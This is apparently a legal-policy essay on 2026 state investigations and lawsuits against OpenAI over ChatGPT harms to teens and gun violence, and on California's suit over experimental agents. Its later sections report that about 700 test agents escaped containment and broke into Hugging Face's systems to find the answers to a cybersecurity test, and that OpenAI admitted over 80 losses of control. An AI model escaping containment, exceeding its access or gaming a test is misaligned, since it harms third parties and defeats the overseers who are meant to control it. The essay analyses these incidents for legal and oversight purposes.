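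OpenAI denies any responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, told Schneider that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", and that the company had volunteered information to the police. The public availability of the facts is a limited defense, because a person who deliberately looks up public facts for a murderer is still helping him. It is more useful as evidence about intent and causation, since answering an apparently ordinary question doesn't suggest a criminal purpose, and the gunman could have found the same facts elsewhere.

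Later in April, Florida expanded its inquiry to include the killings of two University of South Florida doctoral students, after learning that the main suspect had used ChatGPT. On 1 June it also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, and Uthmeier later sought in that suit to restrict the company's development of AI, according to Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*.

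On 8 September Uthmeier called for a law that would let prosecutors seek criminal penalties against companies that own, control or distribute an AI system that takes part in a crime (The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026)). "You can't lock up a company behind bars," he acknowledged, so he proposed fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and possibly a suspension of business in the state (WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026)). He also said his office was examining how much executives knew and how closely they were involved. Prosecuting individuals also carries risks. A Munich court convicted the manager of CompuServe's German business in 1998 over pornography that its customers could reach online, but a higher court acquitted him the next year.

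The proposal suggests that Uthmeier is not confident in existing law. His office didn't specify what a company would have to know or intend to be guilty, and the same question makes the present investigation difficult. If the bill required a criminal purpose, it would add little to existing law on complicity. If it required no guilty state of mind, a developer could commit a crime whenever a user got past its safeguards, however good they were. The bill could instead punish companies that knew of a specific danger and failed to take reasonable precautions, but legislators would then have to define reasonable precautions for a chatbot. No version could apply to the Florida State shooting, because the Constitution bars states from making conduct criminal after the fact.

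Florida had announced no charges against OpenAI by early December 2026. Uthmeier, whom the governor had appointed, had reason to publicize the investigation because he was running in November to keep the office. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told AFP that regulation would be "a much more sensible system" than prosecutions.

### The letters of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, 21 prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and seven other companies about chatbots and gun violence. Bragg and Zach Klein, the city attorney of Columbus, Ohio, lead their group, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence. All five of New York City's district attorneys signed, as did the top prosecutors in Denver and Seattle. The prosecutors cited a mass shooting in Canada and suicides in Florida and Texas, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun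 violence* (2026). The Florida suicide was Sewell Setzer's.

The group asked for five safeguards. Chatbots would refuse to give information that could aid gun violence, such as ways around background checks. If a user showed both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot would enter a "crisis protocol" that the user couldn't escape by claiming to be role-playing. People would review high-risk conversations and refer serious threats to the police or a mental health crisis team. Each company would publish its firearms policies in one place and keep auditing its safeguards for as long as it offered the service.

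None of this is binding, and the signers differ in their power to act on it. Denver's district attorney can sue under Colorado's consumer protection statute, but district attorneys in New York generally lack that civil power and would need a crime to charge. Attorneys general can make a more credible threat. When 42 of them wrote to AI companies in December 2025, they warned that failing to adopt better safeguards "may violate our respective laws" (Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs*). Six months later, several states subpoenaed OpenAI, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026).

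The letters could matter more as evidence that a company knew chatbots might assist a shooting, since a prosecutor must prove awareness of a risk to establish recklessness. They would help much less in a complicity case like Florida's. Prosecutors could not make their case against FedEx even though it had received repeated warnings about particular customers, and a general warning about unidentified users is weaker evidence of intent.

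OpenAI had already adopted human review of possible threats, which is part of what the group wants. It had banned an account linked to the person responsible for the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but did not tell the police because the activity fell below its threshold for reporting. In February 2026 it told Canadian officials that it would make a referral under its revised criteria. By April it had said that trained staff reviewed possible threats and could report imminent, credible danger, according to *New York prosecutors press AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026). The American prosecutors object that OpenAI still has no mandatory policy of alerting the police when a user indicates a plan to harm others.

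A mandatory reporting policy would cause harms that the prosecutors' examples don't show. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so even a very accurate detector would flag many people who pose no danger, including novelists and hunters who mention feeling depressed. Armed police would visit some of them. Other users might stop telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts if they expected it to report them, and would then miss its advice to seek help. Referring suicidal users to a crisis team, which the group's proposal allows, would reduce these harms where such a team exists.

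Prosecutors who want evidence they can use in court may also do better to ask companies to monitor users' messages than to order them to, though some companies will decline. The Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, generally doesn't apply when a company checks messages voluntarily. If the state compelled the checks, defendants could argue that the company was acting for the police and ask judges to exclude what it found. Federal law on child abuse images avoids this problem by requiring companies to report the images they discover without requiring them to search.

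The request for published firearms policies may be the most useful of the five. The group complained that OpenAI's rules mention weapons in general but not firearms specifically. Attorneys general could enforce the promises in a detailed policy, so OpenAI's lawyers have good reason to keep the wording vague.

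## State attorneys general acting together against chatbot makers

State attorneys general had sent chatbot makers similar letters in 2025, and by mid-October 2026 nine states were suing OpenAI. One of the first state cases over generative AI was much smaller. In September 2024 Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarized patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, a claim that its software almost never made up anything serious. Paxton's office concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate.

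Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing. For five years, it had to either explain how it calculated any accuracy figure in its marketing or hire an independent auditor to check the figure. It also had to tell customers about harmful uses of its products that it knew or should have known about. Texas claimed only that hospitals might have relied on a doubtful number, not that any patient was harmed. States now make a similar argument about ChatGPT, but most of OpenAI's claims about safety and reliability are too general to check the way Texas checked a percentage.

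### From joint letters to Kentucky's lawsuit

The attorneys general first confronted chatbot makers as a group over their products' behavior toward children. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to large developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and to smaller companies such as Nomi AI, which makes companion chatbots. The attorneys general cited internal Meta documents that had permitted its chatbots to flirt and act out romances with eight-year-olds, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2025).

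In December, 42 attorneys general asked 13 companies to test their chatbots for safety and warn users about the risks, Law360 reported. Their letter added to earlier complaints by covering "sycophantic and delusional outputs", which can harm adults as well as children. A company can largely meet the earlier complaints by keeping children away from its chatbot, but to make the chatbot less flattering it has to change how the model answers everyone.

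Between the two letters, 36 attorneys general urged Congress not to block state AI laws. Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's attorney general and a leader of a bipartisan task force on AI, said that Congress "hasn't put basic protections in place, and we can't wait".

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), written by lawyers at a firm that defends companies, calls this the first state lawsuit over an AI chatbot. Kentucky alleged that children could easily get around the app's age limits and content filters, and that the company had told parents the service was safe for minors. According to the complaint, one child said more than 50 times that she intended to die by suicide, and the company neither told her parents nor tried to connect her with help.

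Character.AI had announced about three months earlier that it would end open-ended conversations for minors, so it had already made the most obvious change a court could order. Kentucky could still seek penalties and the company's profits from its earlier conduct. The state's complaint was easy to copy because it relied mainly on consumer protection and privacy laws, and most states have similar laws, at least on consumer protection. The private law firm representing Kentucky had also helped lead the opioid and social media cases, so it knew how to bring one state's claims on behalf of others.

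### Florida sues OpenAI

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026, while its criminal investigation continued. It filed in Highlands County and named Sam Altman as a defendant alongside the company. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) brings ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. It accuses Altman of personally pushing the release of GPT-4o without enough safety review, and seeks to hold him personally liable.

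Much of Florida's complaint compares OpenAI's advertising with ChatGPT's failures. The company had told parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and its advertisements suggested using the chatbot to run a 2,000-acre farm or manage health care. The state objects that these advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Some of the state's evidence is weaker than it looks. For example, the complaint cites a study in which about 45% of answers about the news had problems, but the study covered several companies' AI assistants, and problems with news answers are weak evidence of bad advice on crops.

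The claim about children's data is more concrete. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law, requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, if the service is directed to children or knows it is collecting a child's information. Florida alleges that OpenAI knows children under 13 use ChatGPT and collects their data without that consent. The state is suing under its own law rather than the federal one, and argues that breaking the federal law is also an unfair practice under Florida law.

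Florida's lawyers stated in the complaint that they were making no federal claims, which helped keep the case in state court. OpenAI had the case moved to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in September. According to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), the judge held that using a federal law to prove a state consumer claim did not give the federal court jurisdiction, and that "complete preemption" did not apply. Under that rare doctrine, federal law displaces state law so thoroughly that judges treat a state claim as federal. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims.

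On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state wanted to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, and to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT. The state also objected to ChatGPT's use of first-person language and its tendency to prolong conversations. As evidence of danger, it cited several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, including the Hugging Face hack and attempts to break into US government websites.

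No Florida judge appears to have ruled on the state's request for a temporary injunction against OpenAI by early December 2026. To win one, a plaintiff normally has to show that it will probably win the case and that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. The state argued that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed such restrictions and "asked the government to tie them to the mast". That argument is clever but not very strong, because Altman can support limits on every developer and oppose an order that stops only his company without contradicting himself.

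The request to keep minors off ChatGPT also raises a free speech problem. In August 2025 a federal judge refused to order Snapchat to comply with a Florida law restricting children's social media accounts, because the law was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025)). A federal appeals court was more sympathetic that November and let Florida enforce the law while a related case continued. But legislators had passed that law to address children's accounts, whereas Florida is asking a judge to exclude children from ChatGPT under a general consumer law.

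### The June subpoena

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June, less than two weeks after Florida sued. She acted for a coalition of 42 states, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). The states wanted records on advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and OpenAI's methods for keeping people engaged. They also asked about sycophancy, a central complaint in the December letter. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with them (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

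About a week earlier, OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public at a valuation that could approach $1 trillion. This gave the states extra leverage, because investors dislike legal claims of unknown size. Ten states led by Montana also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees share sales, to examine OpenAI's filings especially strictly. They wanted to protect state pension funds that might invest in the company, according to *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*, from the West Virginia Attorney General's Office.

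An attorney general can join a subpoena without committing much money or staff, so the figure of 42 is weak evidence of how many states were ready to sue. Joint investigations usually take years, but eight states went to court separately four months after this one began.

### The eight suits of October

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. All except Arizona had Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The group was smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, and it did not include California or New York, which have far larger legal staffs.

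The states mainly claim that OpenAI called its products safe and trustworthy when it knew they were not. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the states point to an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and to app ratings that described ChatGPT as suitable for children of 12 or 13. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. The alleged harms range from encouraging suicide and delusions to giving poor tax advice.

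The complaints share counsel and much of their text, but they rest on different state laws. Montana adds claims under its privacy law. Arizona relies on its consumer protection statute alone, so it would have few options if a judge read that statute narrowly. After a similar ruling, Arkansas could still pursue its claims for product liability, negligence and public nuisance.

Some of the states suing OpenAI also asked for an order restricting its work on self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Researchers have no accepted way to show this, so a judge would have to either invent a test or issue an order that OpenAI could not satisfy. A more practical order could require specific security measures and an outside review before tests of highly capable agents.

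The states connect the hacks to consumer protection by arguing that OpenAI misled the public into thinking it had tested ChatGPT adequately. The connection is indirect because an experimental agent broke into another company, and people who use ChatGPT for homework or recipes were not its victims. Idaho goes further, alleging "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026)). A consumer statute is an odd way to deal with such a threat, and the allegation may distract from better-documented claims about children if Idaho cannot prove it.

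Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Its attorney general, Brenna Bird, had already led 15 states in demanding answers about the Hugging Face hack, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Because the count is separate, a judge can reject it without weakening the claims about ChatGPT. If the judge lets it proceed, Iowa could seek records of how OpenAI contains its agents during tests. Those records would be useful to other states even if Iowa later lost.

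### Nine courts and the pressure to settle

American courts have no procedure for combining cases from different states' courts. Federal judges can handle related federal cases together before trial, but OpenAI would first have to move the states' suits to federal court. The usual ground for doing so, that the two sides come from different states, does not apply when a state is the plaintiff. Florida got its case sent back to state court, which makes nine separate cases more likely, although the ruling does not bind judges elsewhere.

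OpenAI may therefore have to argue nine times about whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its answers are protected speech and what counts as a violation. Juries would also differ, since West Virginia sued in Mason County, which has about 25,000 people, while Arizona sued in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix and has more than four million. The states can reduce their costs by sharing experts and evidence, but OpenAI's executives might have to testify repeatedly.

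Separate cases also give the states more chances to win. If OpenAI defeated Kansas, Nebraska could still go to trial because it was not a party to the Kansas case. But a loss to Kansas could hurt OpenAI in several other states, because some courts might prevent it from disputing the same facts again. Florida, for example, generally applies this restriction only between the same parties, and differences between the states' laws would also limit how far a finding in one state carried over to another.

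Companies facing claims from many states often pay for a settlement that covers as many of them as possible. Mississippi sued the large cigarette makers in 1994, and other states followed. The companies settled separately with four states, including Florida and Mississippi, then signed a single agreement with the other 46 in November 1998. The early cases gave the remaining states evidence and an idea of what the companies would pay.

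In 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court, and most of the other states in the group filed in their own courts. Fortune reported that the August 2026 settlement resolved claims by nearly every state and valued it at $18 billion. Part of the money depends on whether Meta's competitors accept similar terms. Meta also agreed to block teenagers from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day and to pay for an independent auditor.

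A settlement with OpenAI could borrow several of these terms. An auditor could check whether the company estimates users' ages, limits late-night use by teenagers and directs people in crisis to help. A term on sycophancy would be harder to write, because a chatbot should sometimes agree with its user, and a test that works for one model may not work for the next. The Meta agreement offers no template for testing autonomous agents. If the states want to settle quickly, they may drop demands about frontier development in return for money and child safety measures, which are easier to explain to voters.

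The Meta case also suggests that a settlement could take time. The agreement came almost three years after the joint suit, when a jury in New Mexico had already ruled against Meta and another trial had begun. Meta could afford a large settlement more easily than OpenAI, because it made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, while OpenAI was still losing money in 2026. The states might have to accept payments from OpenAI spread over many years, or less money and stricter limits on conduct.

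### How penalties reach billions of dollars

Florida is seeking up to $10,000 from OpenAI for each willful violation of the state's consumer law, so 100,000 violations would carry a maximum penalty of $1 billion. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI set out to break the law, because a violation also counts as willful when a company ought to have realized that it was treating people unfairly or deceiving them.

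The total depends mainly on what a judge counts as one violation. Florida says in its complaint that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands under 13, but does not give exact numbers. The table is an illustration using invented figures consistent with those descriptions, not an estimate of what OpenAI will pay.

| One violation is... | Assumed number | Maximum at $10,000 each |
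|---|---:|---:|
| A misleading advertisement | 50 | $500,000 |
| A child under 13 whose data OpenAI collected | 30,000 | $300 million |
| A user in Florida | 3 million | $30 billion |
| A conversation, at 100 per user | 300 million | $3 trillion |

How a judge counts violations should depend on what OpenAI did wrong. If the violation was a false advertisement, the judge could count the advertisements or the people who saw them. For unlawful data collection, counting children makes more sense. Counting every ChatGPT conversation would be hard to justify, because most harm nobody and the state would need some basis for treating each as a separate unfair act.

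A California case against Johnson & Johnson shows how much proof counting violations can require. The state accused the company of misleading doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants, and the trial judge set a penalty of $1,250 for each marketing communication counted as a violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties but threw out roughly $42 million for conversations between sales staff and doctors, because the state had not proved what the staff said. OpenAI keeps records of many chatbot conversations, which would help a state prove what was said but could also help the company show that most were harmless.

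Judges rarely impose penalties near the theoretical maximum in cases with millions of possible violations. The Constitution prohibits excessive fines, and a $3 trillion penalty would exceed any plausible valuation of OpenAI. But penalties can be large even with far fewer violations. New Mexico's consumer law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the $375 million penalty against Meta corresponds to at least 75,000 violations. A company negotiating with nine states has to take a penalty of that size seriously, especially if it is about to sell shares.

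### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI says it has built age-specific protections "that many other AI products lack" and that no system can be perfect. It introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stronger safeguards on subjects such as suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the October complaints may have happened before then. If the new safeguards work, a judge has less reason to order changes, although the states could still collect penalties for earlier incidents.

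It is disputed whether the protections in ChatGPT for Teens work. Shortly before the suits, Common Sense Media reported that some of them did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe version. That finding could help the states argue that an injunction is still necessary. But OpenAI can fairly respond to claims of unfairness by saying that no system is perfect, if it took reasonable precautions and the remaining harm was small compared with the benefits. That response is weaker against claims of deception, because the states can ask why OpenAI didn't say the same thing as prominently in its advertisements to parents.

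On rogue agents, OpenAI said it was reviewing cases of misaligned models and had found nothing close to the incident discovered in July. The states could reply that one such incident is enough to show that the company's controls failed. OpenAI's better argument may be legal rather than factual, since it can accept that a test went badly wrong and still deny that the test deceived a consumer in Kansas.

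OpenAI also told the states that it wanted AI policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Meta made a similar appeal after its settlement. The complaint has some merit, because a court order against OpenAI would leave Anthropic and Google free to compete without the same restrictions. It is unlikely to work as a legal defense, since a prosecutor who sues one company first does not normally have to sue all its competitors. It could matter more in settlement talks, where OpenAI might accept limits on its chatbot but ask the states to reduce the payment unless its rivals accepted them too. This would be the reverse of Meta's arrangement but would have the same purpose.

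### Private lawyers paid from recoveries

Many states hire private law firms for large technology cases and pay them a share of any money they win. Companies object that this adds a profit motive to public prosecutions. The criticism applies to at least part of the campaign against OpenAI. In a letter dated 29 April, *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), Iowa Attorney General Bird's office asked for permission to hire Kibler Fowler & Cave on a contingent fee for an investigation and possible lawsuit. The office argued that the claims were complex and that no court had yet decided similar ones.

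The request came about three months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, so Iowa was preparing for a possible suit before it had its most dramatic evidence. The office also said a competitive selection process was not feasible, which makes it harder to know whether another firm would have charged less. Florida uses outside lawyers too. Keller Postman (2026) announced its role on the day the state sued, but neither its announcement nor Florida's complaint shows how the state will pay the firm.

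The fees can be large. Edelson, a firm that has worked on children's privacy cases for Minnesota and Utah, typically charges 20% of the recovery, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* (2025). At that rate, a firm would earn $200 million from a $1 billion settlement and nothing extra from a requirement to test models more carefully. Norton Rose Fulbright stood to earn up to $371 million, or about 27%, of Texas's proposed privacy settlement with Google, which did not require the company to change its business practices.

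Doug Gansler, a former attorney general of Maryland who now defends companies, said that law firms "always shop cases to the AGs". This may help explain why complaints in different states look alike. Similar text does not prove that a case is bad, since lawyers in every state would be describing the same chatbot and company.

Smaller states have a practical reason to hire such firms. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, said his consumer protection team had six or seven lawyers on any given day. A team of that size could not easily review millions of documents from OpenAI while handling its ordinary work. Under a contingent fee, the firm rather than taxpayers bears the cost of the firm's work if the state loses.

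Private lawyers do not always put money first. When Florida requested a temporary injunction, it sought limits on ChatGPT and on the development of new models, not a payment, though the injunction would also have put pressure on OpenAI to settle. An attorney general who wants to protect terms like these could pay the firm a fixed bonus for securing them, or agree on the safety terms before discussing money.

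## California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, a month after eight other states had sued, mostly over what ChatGPT tells its users. California's case is about how OpenAI develops and tests models before it sells them. Every lawyer named on the front page of the complaint works for the state.

In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) running on experimental OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents got into five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its customers'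 other models and applications. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. It disclosed the attack to the public on 21 July, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The known damage was small for a case of this size, so Bonta has to rely largely on what OpenAI had promised and on what its agents might do next time.

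### From letter to lawsuit

Fifteen Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August. They told the company to keep all relevant documents, protect employees who reported misconduct, and stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Only the demand to keep documents had much legal effect, because a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve evidence, and the letter made it hard for OpenAI to claim that it didn't expect one.

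Pennsylvania's announcement also states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI was still testing it. The difference matters because state consumer protection statutes generally cover conduct in trade or commerce, and a company isn't selling anything when it runs an internal experiment. A state could still argue that OpenAI's public statements about its testing helped it sell ChatGPT, which is roughly what California later did.

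On 24 August Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). He called the incident an "AI lab leak". Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September as part of a broader inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. He sued 47 days later, which is quick for an investigation of this kind. The BBC described his suit as apparently the first by a state over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). However, Iowa's October complaint had already included a count about testing agents.

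Bonta is better placed than Marshall to bring such a case. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so its managers presumably made most of the relevant decisions in California. California's Unfair Competition Law covers misconduct in the state even if the victims are elsewhere. Marshall would have to connect an experiment in California to consumers in Alabama.

### What OpenAI had promised

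Under the Unfair Competition Law, a "fraudulent" practice is one likely to deceive members of the public. Bonta doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on its statements or lost money. A single San Francisco judge will probably decide the facts, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that companies have no right to a jury trial in these cases, even when the government seeks penalties.

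The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, with strong monitoring and secure test environments. According to the state, the company actually broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

OpenAI could object that it was describing its research, not advertising a product. Nike tried a similar argument when a San Francisco activist sued it under the Unfair Competition Law. The activist alleged that Nike had made false statements in press releases and letters to universities, which defended conditions in its suppliers' factories after critics called them sweatshops. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 that the statements were commercial speech, which gets less constitutional protection, because Nike had made factual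 claims about its own operations to people who might buy its shoes. The parties settled before any court decided whether the claims were true. If a judge treats OpenAI's statements about its test environment like Nike's statements about its factories, OpenAI will have to defend the accuracy of its blog posts about safety.

Bonta will have more trouble identifying statements that are definite enough to be false and that would matter to a reasonable customer. OpenAI can call a phrase like "robust monitoring" a matter of opinion, but it couldn't say that about a claim that staff watched every test. A student choosing a chatbot for homework probably doesn't ask how the company isolates its next model, though a hospital choosing a supplier might. The state itself says OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and OpenAI's lawyers will argue that nobody who had read those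 warnings could have thought its tests were free of risk.

Boone reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's own study, published about a month after an early October disclosure, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The study is useful evidence of future danger but much weaker evidence of deception, because a finding from November doesn't show what OpenAI knew when it made its earlier promises.

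### Public nuisance without a polluted river

The nuisance claim is more ambitious, because it could succeed against a developer that had made no promises. California's 1872 Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything that injures health, offends the senses or obstructs the free use of property, in a way that interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Judges also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable, so they weigh the harm against the usefulness of the conduct.

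The state must prove that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the interference, but not that OpenAI wanted the attack. Bonta therefore avoids the problem of criminal intent that makes Florida's investigation difficult.

Bonta's best precedent is a case about lead paint. Ten California cities and counties sued companies that had promoted the paint for use inside homes decades earlier. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld much of a ruling against three of the companies, because they had promoted the paint while knowing that it could poison children. The three later agreed to pay $305 million. OpenAI's long record of warnings about cyberattacks could help Bonta prove that it also knew of the danger.

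Other judges have read nuisance law more narrowly. In 2021 a judge in Orange County ruled for four opioid makers because the local governments suing them had not shown how many improper prescriptions resulted from the companies' marketing. That same month Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not extend to the marketing and sale of lawful drugs. Causation is easier for Bonta to prove than it was for those plaintiffs, since OpenAI accepts that its models broke into Hugging Face. His suit also doesn't concern the sale of a product.

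Bonta will find it harder to prove that the interference was public. The July attack was on one company, which could sue for its own losses. The state answers that OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases holding health information. It adds that a future loss of control could threaten anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection. That last argument is too broad as it stands, because it would make a nuisance of any laboratory that could have a serious accident, even if it never had one. California judges can stop a threatened nuisance, but they normally want proof that the harm is likely, not just possible. The repeated incidents therefore matter more to his case than his warnings about the power grid.

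The parties will also disagree about what was unreasonable. The state stresses that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models for experiments. There is a good reason to do this, because testers can't learn what a model could do for a criminal if it refuses to help. Bonta would do better to concede this and argue that such tests need stronger containment and closer supervision than OpenAI provided.

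He alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. If staff saw the signs and carried on, the state has a strong case that OpenAI knowingly endangered others. Missing the signs would be evidence of carelessness, which may still be unreasonable but fits less well with the complaint's claim that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Internal messages would probably show whether staff saw them.

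### More than 80 losses of control

According to the state, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's report on the complaint.

A company's own admission is usually admissible against it. How much this one proves depends on what counts as losing control. The term could cover both an agent that briefly used a website it wasn't supposed to visit and one that hacked a government database. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said most of the cases the company had identified were low-severity and had little or no impact, according to Bot Mutiny. If nearly all of them were that minor, the total sounds worse than it is. But 80 minor containment failures would still be a poor record for a company that said it was in control.

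The gap between the two figures doesn't by itself prove deception, because companies have no general duty to publish every fact. Under the Unfair Competition Law, an omission counts as deceptive if it contradicts something the company said or if the company had a duty to disclose the missing fact. If OpenAI presented the 27 incidents as a complete list, Bonta has a strong argument. If it presented them as the more serious ones, he has to show that it left out others that were just as serious.

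The state also accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation. It alleges that the company refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents" and answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) leads with this accusation. OpenAI told the BBC that it had been transparent and responsive.

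It is hard to judge who is right without seeing the documents. Some redactions may be sensible, because messages to hacked organizations could describe unfixed security flaws. A slow or incomplete response to a subpoena is not obviously an unfair business practice, and the state's usual remedy is to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. But suing gave Bonta the right to question OpenAI's staff under oath and to make the company justify to a judge any document it withholds. The accusation also supports a request for outside supervision, because a judge has less reason to let OpenAI monitor its own compliance if it won't tell a state investigator what happened.

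### What a judge could order

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the nuisance. He also asks for civil penalties, restitution and any profits that OpenAI made from the violations.

The size of the penalties depends on how a judge counts violations. Bonta is seeking the maximum of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. If the judge counted 80 incidents, the maximum would be $400,000. Counting each of the 700 agents would raise it to $3.5 million. The total would be large only if the judge counted each person who received OpenAI's misleading statements. For a million Californians, the maximum would be $5 billion. Nuisance law carries no such penalties, so the state's financial leverage depends almost entirely on proving deception.

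To hold the foundation liable for what the company did, Bonta will have to show that the foundation took part in the violations or had enough control over testing to share responsibility. The powers of the foundation's safety committee under the 2025 restructuring agreement may help him.

Restitution would do little for Hugging Face, because it returns money that the defendant took from people, and OpenAI took no money from Hugging Face in the attack. Profits are also difficult to trace to failed tests of models that were not on sale.

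An injunction would matter more, but judges usually grant one only against conduct that is likely to continue, and OpenAI has already weakened the case for one. It says it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that after Florida asked a court in September to limit OpenAI's development work, the company also said it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards. Bonta can reply that OpenAI paused voluntarily and could resume at any time.

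One practical outcome would be an order requiring OpenAI to keep the safeguards it has announced. OpenAI would struggle to argue that its own safeguards are unworkable, and the state could seek up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of the order. The order would have to describe the safeguards precisely, since an instruction to test models "adequately" would be too vague to enforce, like the FTC's order against LabMD.

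If Bonta asks for a temporary order before trial, he will have an advantage that private plaintiffs lack. When a California government body shows that it will probably win under a statute that provides for injunctions, judges presume that the public interest outweighs the harm to the defendant. OpenAI could rebut that presumption by proving that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm. An order to halt all frontier training might well do such harm, but one requiring people to supervise dangerous tests would not.

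### OpenAI's reply

Pusateri told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He is largely right about the facts. According to the BBC, Anthropic, Meta and Google have also said that their models carried out similar attacks. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes other companies reporting their own incidents after OpenAI did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, according to Johnson.

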